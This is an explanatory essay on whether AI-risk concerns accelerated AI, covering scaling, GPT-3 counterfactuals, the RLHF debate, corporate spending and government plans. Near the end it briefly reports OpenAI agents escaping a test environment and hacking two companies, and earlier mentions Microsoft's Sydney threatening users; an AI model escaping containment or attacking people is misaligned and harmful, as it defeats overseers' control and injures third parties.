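Large companies had hired AI researchers, but that did not commit them to training enormous models. The largest leap in language models came from OpenAI in 2020, and several of the people behind it were worried about AI. How much time they saved depends on how soon someone else would have made the same leap.

### How deep learning scaled

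A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, a computer runs it on examples, measures the error and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces it. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. For models like OpenAI's GPT series, a good approximation is:

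operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Chips designed for video games made deep learning affordable. Drawing a game means doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and so does training a neural network. In 2007 Nvidia, which sold most of its chips to gamers, released software that let scientists program the chips for other work. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the bidding for Geoffrey Hinton and his students in 2012, took less than a week to train on two gaming cards.

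| Date | Model | Built by | Parameters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 60 million | Image recognition |
| 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence model | Google | 380 million | Translation |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | 210 million | Translation |
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 117 million | General language tasks |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million | Language understanding, later web search |
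| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Language research, including safety |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Training large models on its chips |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | Comparing training methods |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | Language research and office software |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Language research, and a lead over rivals |

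The transformer was probably the most important of these. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, but a transformer processes a whole passage at once during training, which uses far more of a chip's capacity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch as a huge improvement that grew with model size. The Google researchers who designed the transformer wanted to improve translation, and nothing suggests that fear of AI motivated them.

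Alec Radford's first GPT model at OpenAI also had little to do with fear of AI. He trained a transformer on a large amount of ordinary text before adapting it to particular tasks. Two other groups had published similar methods for older kinds of network earlier that year, and Google's BERT followed four months later, so the idea would have arrived at about the same time without Radford.

The later models are less independent of OpenAI than they look. Nvidia's model was an enlarged GPT-2, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI seven months before it announced Turing-NLG. We therefore can't assume that either company would have built the same model if OpenAI had not existed.

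### Predictable improvement

In December 2017 researchers at Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew. The pattern held for translation, speech, images and language. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws extended it to parameters and computing power. For language models, it found roughly:

error ∝ computing^−0.05

Training a model with ten times the computing power reduces its error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. The improvement is small, but a laboratory could now estimate how much better a model would be before paying to train it.

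Four of the paper's authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Other researchers were close behind them, or ahead. Baidu had published its curves two years earlier, and in September 2019 a group centred on MIT published a formula covering both data and model size. Baidu's interest had some connection to the people who later worried about AI, because Amodei had worked there in 2014 and 2015 on a speech system that improved steadily with more data. But his colleagues continued without him, and he was not an author of the 2017 study.

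The 2020 paper also wrongly recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. It showed this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same computing power. Laboratories that followed the earlier advice wasted some of their computing power for two years, which offset part of any time the paper had saved.

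### How close was anyone else to GPT-3?

Other researchers would have been more likely to discover the scaling laws than to act on them. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 of the advanced chips Microsoft was about to supply. At the time, university labs considered ten chips a luxury. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

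Fear of AI was one of several reasons OpenAI's leaders were in a hurry to scale. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that it would have time to make the model safe before rivals caught up. He had also told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people. But Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious thing possible.

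One way to estimate OpenAI's lead over Google is to start from T5, Google's largest ordinary language model at the time. GPT-3 took about 9.5 times as much computing to train. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At that rate, a 9.5-fold increase takes 16 months. If Google had kept enlarging its language models that quickly, it would have reached GPT-3's scale in February 2021, nine months after OpenAI.

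The models that followed GPT-3 give a similar figure.

| Model | Built by | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |

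These dates need some correction. DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, only seven months after GPT-3, but didn't publish it until a year later. Huawei's model had more parameters than GPT-3 but learned from far less text, so training it took less than a fifth as much computation.

All five developers also knew that GPT-3 worked. Like the Soviet leaders after Hiroshima, they were spending money on a technology that had already been shown to work. The lag therefore measures how long they took to follow OpenAI, and they would probably have taken longer without its example. DeepMind had a further advantage because Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in 2019, brought a memo arguing for larger language models.

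Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing for one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. This suggests a longer delay, although Google's researchers were already comfortable with enormous models. In January 2017 they described a network with up to 137 billion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for each word. In June 2020, too soon to be responding to GPT-3, they described a translation model of the same general kind with 600 billion parameters.

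The work of Chinese laboratories is better evidence that they could build large models than that they would have done so without OpenAI's example. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got a billion dollars for such a model without a clear idea of its use. Once OpenAI had shown that large models worked, Huawei built one within a year, and Baidu released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT.

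If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, something like it would plausibly have arrived one to two years later. The delay would be closer to one year if Google or Microsoft had kept scaling at the usual pace, and closer to two if executives had seen no reason to pay for larger models.

### Training on human judgements

People worried about AI also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF as a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

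The motive is unusually clear. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, wanted to solve the basic problems of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, so that researchers could move on to harder ones. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare its attempts. By 2022 OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-3, and people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

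In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought safety researchers were generally too few to account for much of the progress in AI. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its convenient chat window and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good the models had already become.

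Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and human feedback gave companies much finer control. He also pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab with a comparable system for training its models, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If RLHF was so obviously useful, he reasoned, companies with no interest in safety should have been using it already.

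In that discussion, Christiano compared two versions of OpenAI's model. The first learned by imitating highly rated answers, and the later one used RLHF. He thought the later one was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data, and an average score is a poor measure of how often a chatbot will embarrass the company that owns it.

Habryka's example was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that its behaviour showed how poor the alternatives were. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, so the example is weak evidence for either view.

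Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good because he wanted to make useful products. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was a poor example of what people without such concerns would do. Academic researchers are a better example. A group at the University of Texas had trained programs on human approval by 2009, and others were applying human judgements to translation and summaries before 2020. Others would have pursued the general idea without Christiano, though perhaps they would not have tried to make it work on large language models.

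Chatbots that companies held back show that a product like ChatGPT was close. Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters, in May 2021. LaMDA learned from people's ratings without reinforcement learning, and Google kept it from the public, partly because it feared damage to its reputation. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By then, two of LaMDA's creators had left Google to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out.

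Character.AI is the best evidence that ChatGPT was replaceable, because its founders wanted to release a chatbot and could build it without OpenAI's version of RLHF. But it mostly played fictional characters. Without ChatGPT, a popular general assistant might have taken several more months to appear, or longer if Google had stayed nervous about releasing one.

### The case against Anthropic's founders

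In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". They had scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3, published the methods, and then started a competitor to OpenAI. He guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

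Ellen's argument depends on whether anyone else was ready to take the same steps. He pointed to the caution of Google's executives and China's lack of interest. He also noted that OpenAI's researchers had shown Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 to overcome his doubts about Microsoft's planned investment. Without that model, Microsoft might not have paid for the computers that trained GPT-3.

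Some of Ellen's evidence is weak. He wrote that Google had avoided training on copyrighted text and that nobody had trained on a library-sized collection. But Google trained BERT partly on thousands of novels and T5 on hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, much of it under copyright. The largest version of T5 processed about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Ellen acknowledged that his analysis was not balanced, and that Sutskever and Radford, who did not leave with Amodei, had also driven the scaling.

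Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round, replied that critics were wrong to think AI would have progressed much more slowly without his money. He argued that well-known AI founders had no trouble raising funds, so ordinary investors would have funded them instead. This answers a complaint about his investment, but not Ellen's complaint about GPT-3, which predated his investment. An Anthropic employee said many of the factual claims were wrong and disputed Hao's reliability, but didn't go through the claims in detail.

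Another critic accepted that GPT-3 had sped up AI but thought the world was better for it. He argued that if careful people had stayed away, less careful ones would have scaled the models later on faster chips, and progress would have been more abrupt. He was defending the acceleration, so his argument supports Ellen on the historical question.

Supporters of Anthropic can also point to how close the leading laboratories now are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. Removing one laboratory in 2025 would therefore have set back the best available model by a few months at most. But the top ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all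 of which had founders who had spoken about the dangers of AI. The others could have made up for the loss of any one of these laboratories, but losing all of them might still have made a large difference. The gap in 2025 is also weak evidence about 2019, when far fewer companies were trying to scale deep learning.

### Does the trend in computing change?

If worried people sped up scaling, the computing power used to train the largest models might have grown faster after they arrived. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this computing power grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. The table shows a rough test using three well-known models, with Epoch AI's estimates for AlexNet and GPT-4.

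| Period | Total growth in computing | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 670,000-fold | 7.7 | 5.7-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 67-fold | 2.8 | 4.5-fold |

The computing used to train AI models grew slightly more slowly after GPT-3. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no obvious jump in 2020 in the longer trend either. GPT-3 was a leap for language models but not for AI as a whole, since Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had used about as much computing as GPT-3 required to train AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, in 2017.

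The effect of OpenAI's founding in December 2015 is harder to judge. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers identified a new group of much larger models that began at about that time. The first of these models was an early version of AlphaGo, which had beaten a professional player two months before OpenAI was founded, so OpenAI can't have caused the change. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, may have caused it, and DeepMind had received money and introductions from people worried about AI.

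An unbroken trend would not prove that these companies made no difference, because their models are part of the trend. Suppose that without them, the computing used in the largest training runs would have grown threefold a year from the start of 2016, instead of fivefold. After four years, the largest run would have been 81 times its original size rather than 625 times, and reaching 625 times would have taken almost two more years. A chart of what actually happened would still show a straight line of fivefold growth.

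There is some reason to think that deep learning might have scaled more slowly without people worried about AI. Space War puts the growth in training compute at roughly four times the pace of Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. Better chips alone could not keep up with that growth, so companies had to spend much more on each new generation of models. Unlike falling chip prices, which benefit everybody, this extra spending depended on particular companies agreeing to it.

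### If ideas matter more than hardware

Computing power is also only part of what makes a model better. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. He was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

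Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Later training, including reinforcement learning, accounted for the difference in scores. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but outside estimates also give algorithms a large role.

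If computing grows by a factor of c each year and algorithms make it e times as effective, their combined effect is c × e. The share due to algorithms is log e ÷ (log c + log e). The table uses c = 5.3, equivalent to doubling every five months.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 40% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 52% |
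| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 62% |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 71% |

The earlier study's figure and the highest two come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. The paper's own estimates measure how much the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. Catching up to an existing level may be easier than improving the best models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress.

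If ideas account for half or more of the progress, a steady trend in computing is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the worried researchers. They could have brought forward an important idea, or delayed one by drawing people away from other work, without changing the computing trend. The pace of capability progress does sometimes change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024. It links this to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

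But ideas and computing are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small models and much more in large ones. The transformer was one of them, so scaling up made Google's idea more valuable. Researchers also need computing to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In that model, doubling the computing for experiments would speed up progress by 37 per cent with the same researchers.

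Progress credited to "algorithms" can also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Many groups were collecting and cleaning text, so the progress from data is easier to replace than a single discovery.

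### Warnings and the people who heeded them

Even if Amodei's work on GPT-3 saved a year, the warnings about AI were not necessarily the cause. As with Szilard's work on the nuclear reactor, we have to ask whether Amodei would have done the same work without the warnings. He had seen the benefits of scaling at Baidu and had worked at Google before he joined OpenAI, so he would probably have gone on training large networks somewhere, though perhaps with less urgency.

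Concern about AI is more clearly linked to the work on RLHF. Christiano started on it because of the alignment problem and might otherwise have worked on something else. But Google and Character.AI built chatbots without his version of the method, so it is less clear how much time his work saved.

The strongest link between the warnings and GPT-3 is OpenAI, which probably would not have begun in 2015 without the fear of AI. Sutskever would then most likely have stayed at Google, where he might have argued for larger language models. Google had more computers than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, but he would have needed approval from executives who were slow to back such models even after GPT-3. A model like GPT-3 would have arrived one to two years later if they had refused, and with much less delay if they had agreed.

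## Did money for AI follow warnings or working results?

Each new generation of models cost far more than the last, so funders had to keep approving larger sums. If warnings sped up AI, some of that money should have followed them. It might instead have followed demonstrations of working systems, as Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb followed Hiroshima.

| Date | Working result | Warning |
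|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
| May 2023 | | Statement by researchers and company heads that AI could cause human extinction |
| June 2024 | | Essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher |
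| January 2025 | R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos finds long-hidden flaws in common software | |
| June and July 2026 | | Anthropic's call for a way to pause AI, then a petition by AI company staff |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Public warnings by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

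Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Six weeks earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had sent an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. He admitted that he had dismissed the leading AI laboratories while they were competing to build AI that played games, but changed his mind when they built language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy (Scott, 2019).

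Microsoft took about six months to train its own version of Google's BERT, even though it had Google's design to work from. Meanwhile, Google had put similar models into its search engine, and one measure of how well it answered questions had risen by ten percentage points. Scott wrote in an email that the gap had made him "very, very worried". Nadella replied the same day, copying in the chief financial officer, that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal.

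This email exchange is strong evidence that commercial rivalry drove Microsoft's decision to invest in AI. The people making the decision wrote privately just before they made it, and Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting the investment. The published text does not mention any danger from AI, but much of the email is blacked out, so the omission is only weak evidence that danger played no part.

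Scott was worried by a working result, but it was Google's rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI still had much to prove, and Scott testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of its claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI*).

Microsoft made a second large investment in 2021, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft’s OpenAI focus stemmed from Google fears, email suggests*. It announced a third in January 2023, widely reported as $10 billion, and in a 2025 filing it put its total commitment at $13 billion, so most of the money came less than two months after ChatGPT's release. But the companies had been in talks since at least October 2022, and OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to Gates that September. This private demonstration, rather than ChatGPT's public release, probably helped persuade Microsoft. The pause letter and the extinction statement can't have influenced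 the deal, because they didn't exist yet.

### Spending before and after ChatGPT

The largest technology companies' annual results list what they spend on buildings, computers and other equipment, shown here in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial years end in June, and Meta's totals include payments on some leases.

| Year | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
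| 2019 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 15.4 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 53.4 |
| 2021 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 64.4 |
| 2022 | 23.9 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 87.4 |
| 2023 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 88.5 |
| 2024 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 136.2 |
| 2025 | 64.6 | 91.4 | 72.2 | 228.2 |

Spending rose by 65 per cent in the three years before ChatGPT and by only 1 per cent in 2023, then surged in 2024 and 2025. Someone who looked only at 2023 might conclude that ChatGPT had made no difference.

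The totals don't show how the companies changed what they were buying. Alphabet, for example, told shareholders in February 2023 that it would spend more on computing and less on offices. Sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips, which train most large models, are a better guide to spending on AI. They rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. Nvidia forecast the jump on 24 May and attributed it to demand for generative AI, which produces text and images.

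Some of the money would have come without ChatGPT. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Meta told shareholders that AI would account for almost all of the growth in its capital spending in 2023. The company mainly wanted better recommendations and advertising. It reduced its planned spending during 2023, partly to save money.

By 2024, executives were citing demand and competition to justify the spending. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors that July that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than build it too late. Executives have a reason to talk to shareholders about demand, and they might not mention fear of AI even if it was driving their spending. But Scott had given much the same reasons in private.

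DeepSeek's model could have reduced spending, because the company said it had trained the model cheaply. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether anyone would need so many chips. A week later, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion that year, and it eventually spent $91 billion. A demonstration can therefore make investors doubt the need for spending as well as encourage it.

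Aschenbrenner did raise money directly from his warning, by starting an investment fund after publishing his essays. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. But he had also predicted enormous growth in AI, which would attract investors whether or not they shared his fears. Also, when a fund buys existing shares from other investors, the companies get little new money to build with.

### Musk signs a letter and starts a company

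Elon Musk is the obvious example of someone who warned about AI and then paid to build it, but the pause letter he signed didn't lead to his AI company, xAI. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter on 22 March, and Musk announced the company in July.

In a television interview that April, Musk said he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe. He argued that such a machine would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because it would find them interesting. He also complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. In July he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. In 2015, Altman had given Musk much the same argument for starting OpenAI.

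Musk had feared AI for years, so he may have meant this. But fear alone doesn't explain why he acted in 2023, when ChatGPT had just shown that chatbots could attract a huge audience and had brought fame to OpenAI, the laboratory he had left. A pause would also have given a newcomer time to catch up. His outside investors had more ordinary reasons. When they put $6 billion into xAI in May 2024, they could see that people would pay for chatbots. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that AI had been a risky investment in OpenAI's early years but was now "traditional investment in something we know works".

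### What governments wrote

China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* that this was less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. CNAS (2017) describes AlphaGo as perhaps a second "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Quartz reports that AlphaGo's victories played a role in the plan. CNAS and Quartz both rely on the same two unnamed professors, who had advised the government and spoken to The New York Times, so their accounts count as one piece of evidence.

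Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started China's 2017 AI plan. In May 2017, the month he lost, the Times was already reporting that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar AI programme, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI*. Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 was early enough, but Chinese policy on AI was older than that. Officials wrote the May 2016 *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, to carry out instructions from 2015 and to create "new momentum for economic development". Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily well before the government set its targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). AlphaGo probably made the 2017 plan more ambitious or urgent without being the reason for it.

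*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from China's State Council, gives its aims as seizing a strategic opportunity and building a "first-mover advantage". A vice minister presented the plan as a step towards global leadership in science and technology, according to China Daily's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The plan also discusses risks to jobs, privacy and ethics, but as problems to manage as AI develops.

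In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) justifies this by the military and economic advantages of leading in key technologies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). But the commission's key findings described Chinese investment in AI for growth and military use, not a project to build AGI, and put the United States ahead in AI models.

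When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time. DeepSeek's model later seemed to prove him right, but it came out two months after the recommendation, so it can't have been the cause.

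Aschenbrenner's essays are a more plausible influence. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading laboratories in a national project by 2027 or 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI to a wide audience, though people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. The commission made its recommendation five months after the essays appeared. Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed it but did not say where he got the idea. The commission can only advise, so its recommendation committed no money.

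President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Department of Energy to build a computing platform and use AI to speed up scientific research. He cited a race for "global technology dominance", economic growth and national security. The order included rules on cybersecurity and vetting users, but no warning that AI itself might be catastrophic. It also provided no new money, and the work depended on funds from Congress.

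The reasons had changed only a little by October 2026, when Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote that it would keep America in the lead and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that a week earlier he had hosted AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The promise of protection may partly reflect that summer's warnings, but Trump gave the task force the job of coordinating the government's efforts and did not announce a budget.

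| Government text | Danger from AI | A rival | Economic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan, 2017 | Jobs, privacy and ethics | International competition | A main aim |
| Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Not a reason given | China | Benefits of leading |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Not a reason given | A race for dominance | Growth and productivity |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Hinted at in the promise of protection | Keeping America's lead | Better lives for Americans |

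Warnings about AI may also have made the American government more careful. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026 as a move away from the fairly free hand Trump first gave the companies. If directives like these slow development, the warnings that prompted them have a negative A.

### The trouble with before and after

Comparing spending before and after a warning, the simplest way to measure its effect, gives misleading results when the warning is itself a response to a breakthrough. The pause letter came eight days after the release of GPT-4. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a series of disclosures by AI laboratories that led up to the petition of July 2026. In the last, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least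 two companies. Some weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist called for restraint within days of the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year. A breakthrough in December persuades it to spend $16 billion the next year, and a famous warning in March changes nothing. Comparing the two years credits the warning with $6 billion. A better comparison starts from what the company was already planning just before the warning:

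warning's effect = plan after − plan just before − change due to other news in between

Comparing company spending forecasts from before and after the pause letter gives a rough test of whether it increased investment. In February 2023, Meta expected to spend $30 billion to $33 billion that year. It gave the same figures in April, after the letter, and lowered them to between $27 billion and $30 billion in July, after the extinction statement. Alphabet expected in February to spend about as much as in 2022, and in April it expected to spend modestly more. But Google had released its chatbot Bard in March and was competing with Microsoft's new AI search, which is a more likely reason for the increase than the letter. Forecasts from two companies over a few months can't rule out an influence, especially a slow one, but most of the spending they forecast after the letter was already planned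 before it.

The effect of Bostrom's book is easier to isolate, because no breakthrough as public as ChatGPT came just before it. The book helped prompt Musk's early gifts to AI research, but those came to tens of millions of dollars, while the three companies in the table spent $228 billion in 2025 alone. But as with the first $6,000 for uranium research, the gifts' small share of the money doesn't show how much the warning sped up development.

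Convincing evidence that a warning had a separate effect would be a budget drafted after a breakthrough but before the warning, a larger budget approved soon after the warning, and private minutes in which the people in charge gave the warning as their reason. The evidence would be stronger if similar companies that saw the breakthrough but ignored the warning had left their budgets unchanged. Nothing made public about the spending surge after ChatGPT comes close to this. For the earlier investment, the closest record is the Microsoft emails, in which the reason given is competition with Google.

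### Is fear of a rival a warning?

Some people would say this undercounts warnings, because fear of a rival is also a warning. Einstein's letter was a warning of this kind, and so was Helberg's remark about China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports another from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". If such statements count, warnings appear in most of the American government's reasons for developing AI.

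But rivals also compete over harmless things. Scott would have had the same reason to worry if Google had built a better spreadsheet. He learned about Google's lead from its products and from his own engineers' failure to match them, and he didn't need anyone to tell him AI was dangerous.

It helps to ask whether the argument would still make sense if the technology were harmless. Scott's would, but Altman's argument for founding OpenAI would not, because he started from the question of whether anyone could stop AI. Bessent's is harder to place. He needed to believe that AI would be powerful enough to decide which country dominated the other, but not that it might escape human control. Both people worried about AI and people who simply wanted to build it spent years arguing that it would be that powerful. By 2026 Bessent could also have reached that view by watching what the models did.

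## How large do people estimate the speed-up of AI to be?

Few people who argue over whether warnings sped up AI have said by how much. The estimates range from less than a week to 40 years, and they are for speed-ups from different causes. Most come from online comments written in 2023, often only a sentence or two long.

Alexander Berger, co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen's view in an interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). By Berger's account, Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Nielsen gave no figure for the speed-up. Berger didn't say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was bad, but he had seen little discussion of it among effective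 altruists. A tweet quoted in *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* suggests how it could have happened. Its author wrote that many of the most talented people they knew who were building AGI had become interested partly because of arguments about safety.

### What each figure refers to

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka wrote that effective altruists, rationalists (the community around his forum, LessWrong) and ideas about AI alignment had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought they had made a "quite large" difference to when AGI would arrive. A commenter took this to mean more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months, and asked if that was right. Habryka replied that a decade seemed extreme as an average estimate, and put the probability of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3 per cent.

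Another commenter put the expected speed-up, the probability-weighted average of the possibilities, at around five years. This person gave no reasoning and was very angry about what had happened. A member of the team that had revived LessWrong was surprised the figure was so low, because they had thought people believed it was 10 to 40 years. Neither that range nor the 6 to 48 months mentioned in a question was anyone's own estimate.

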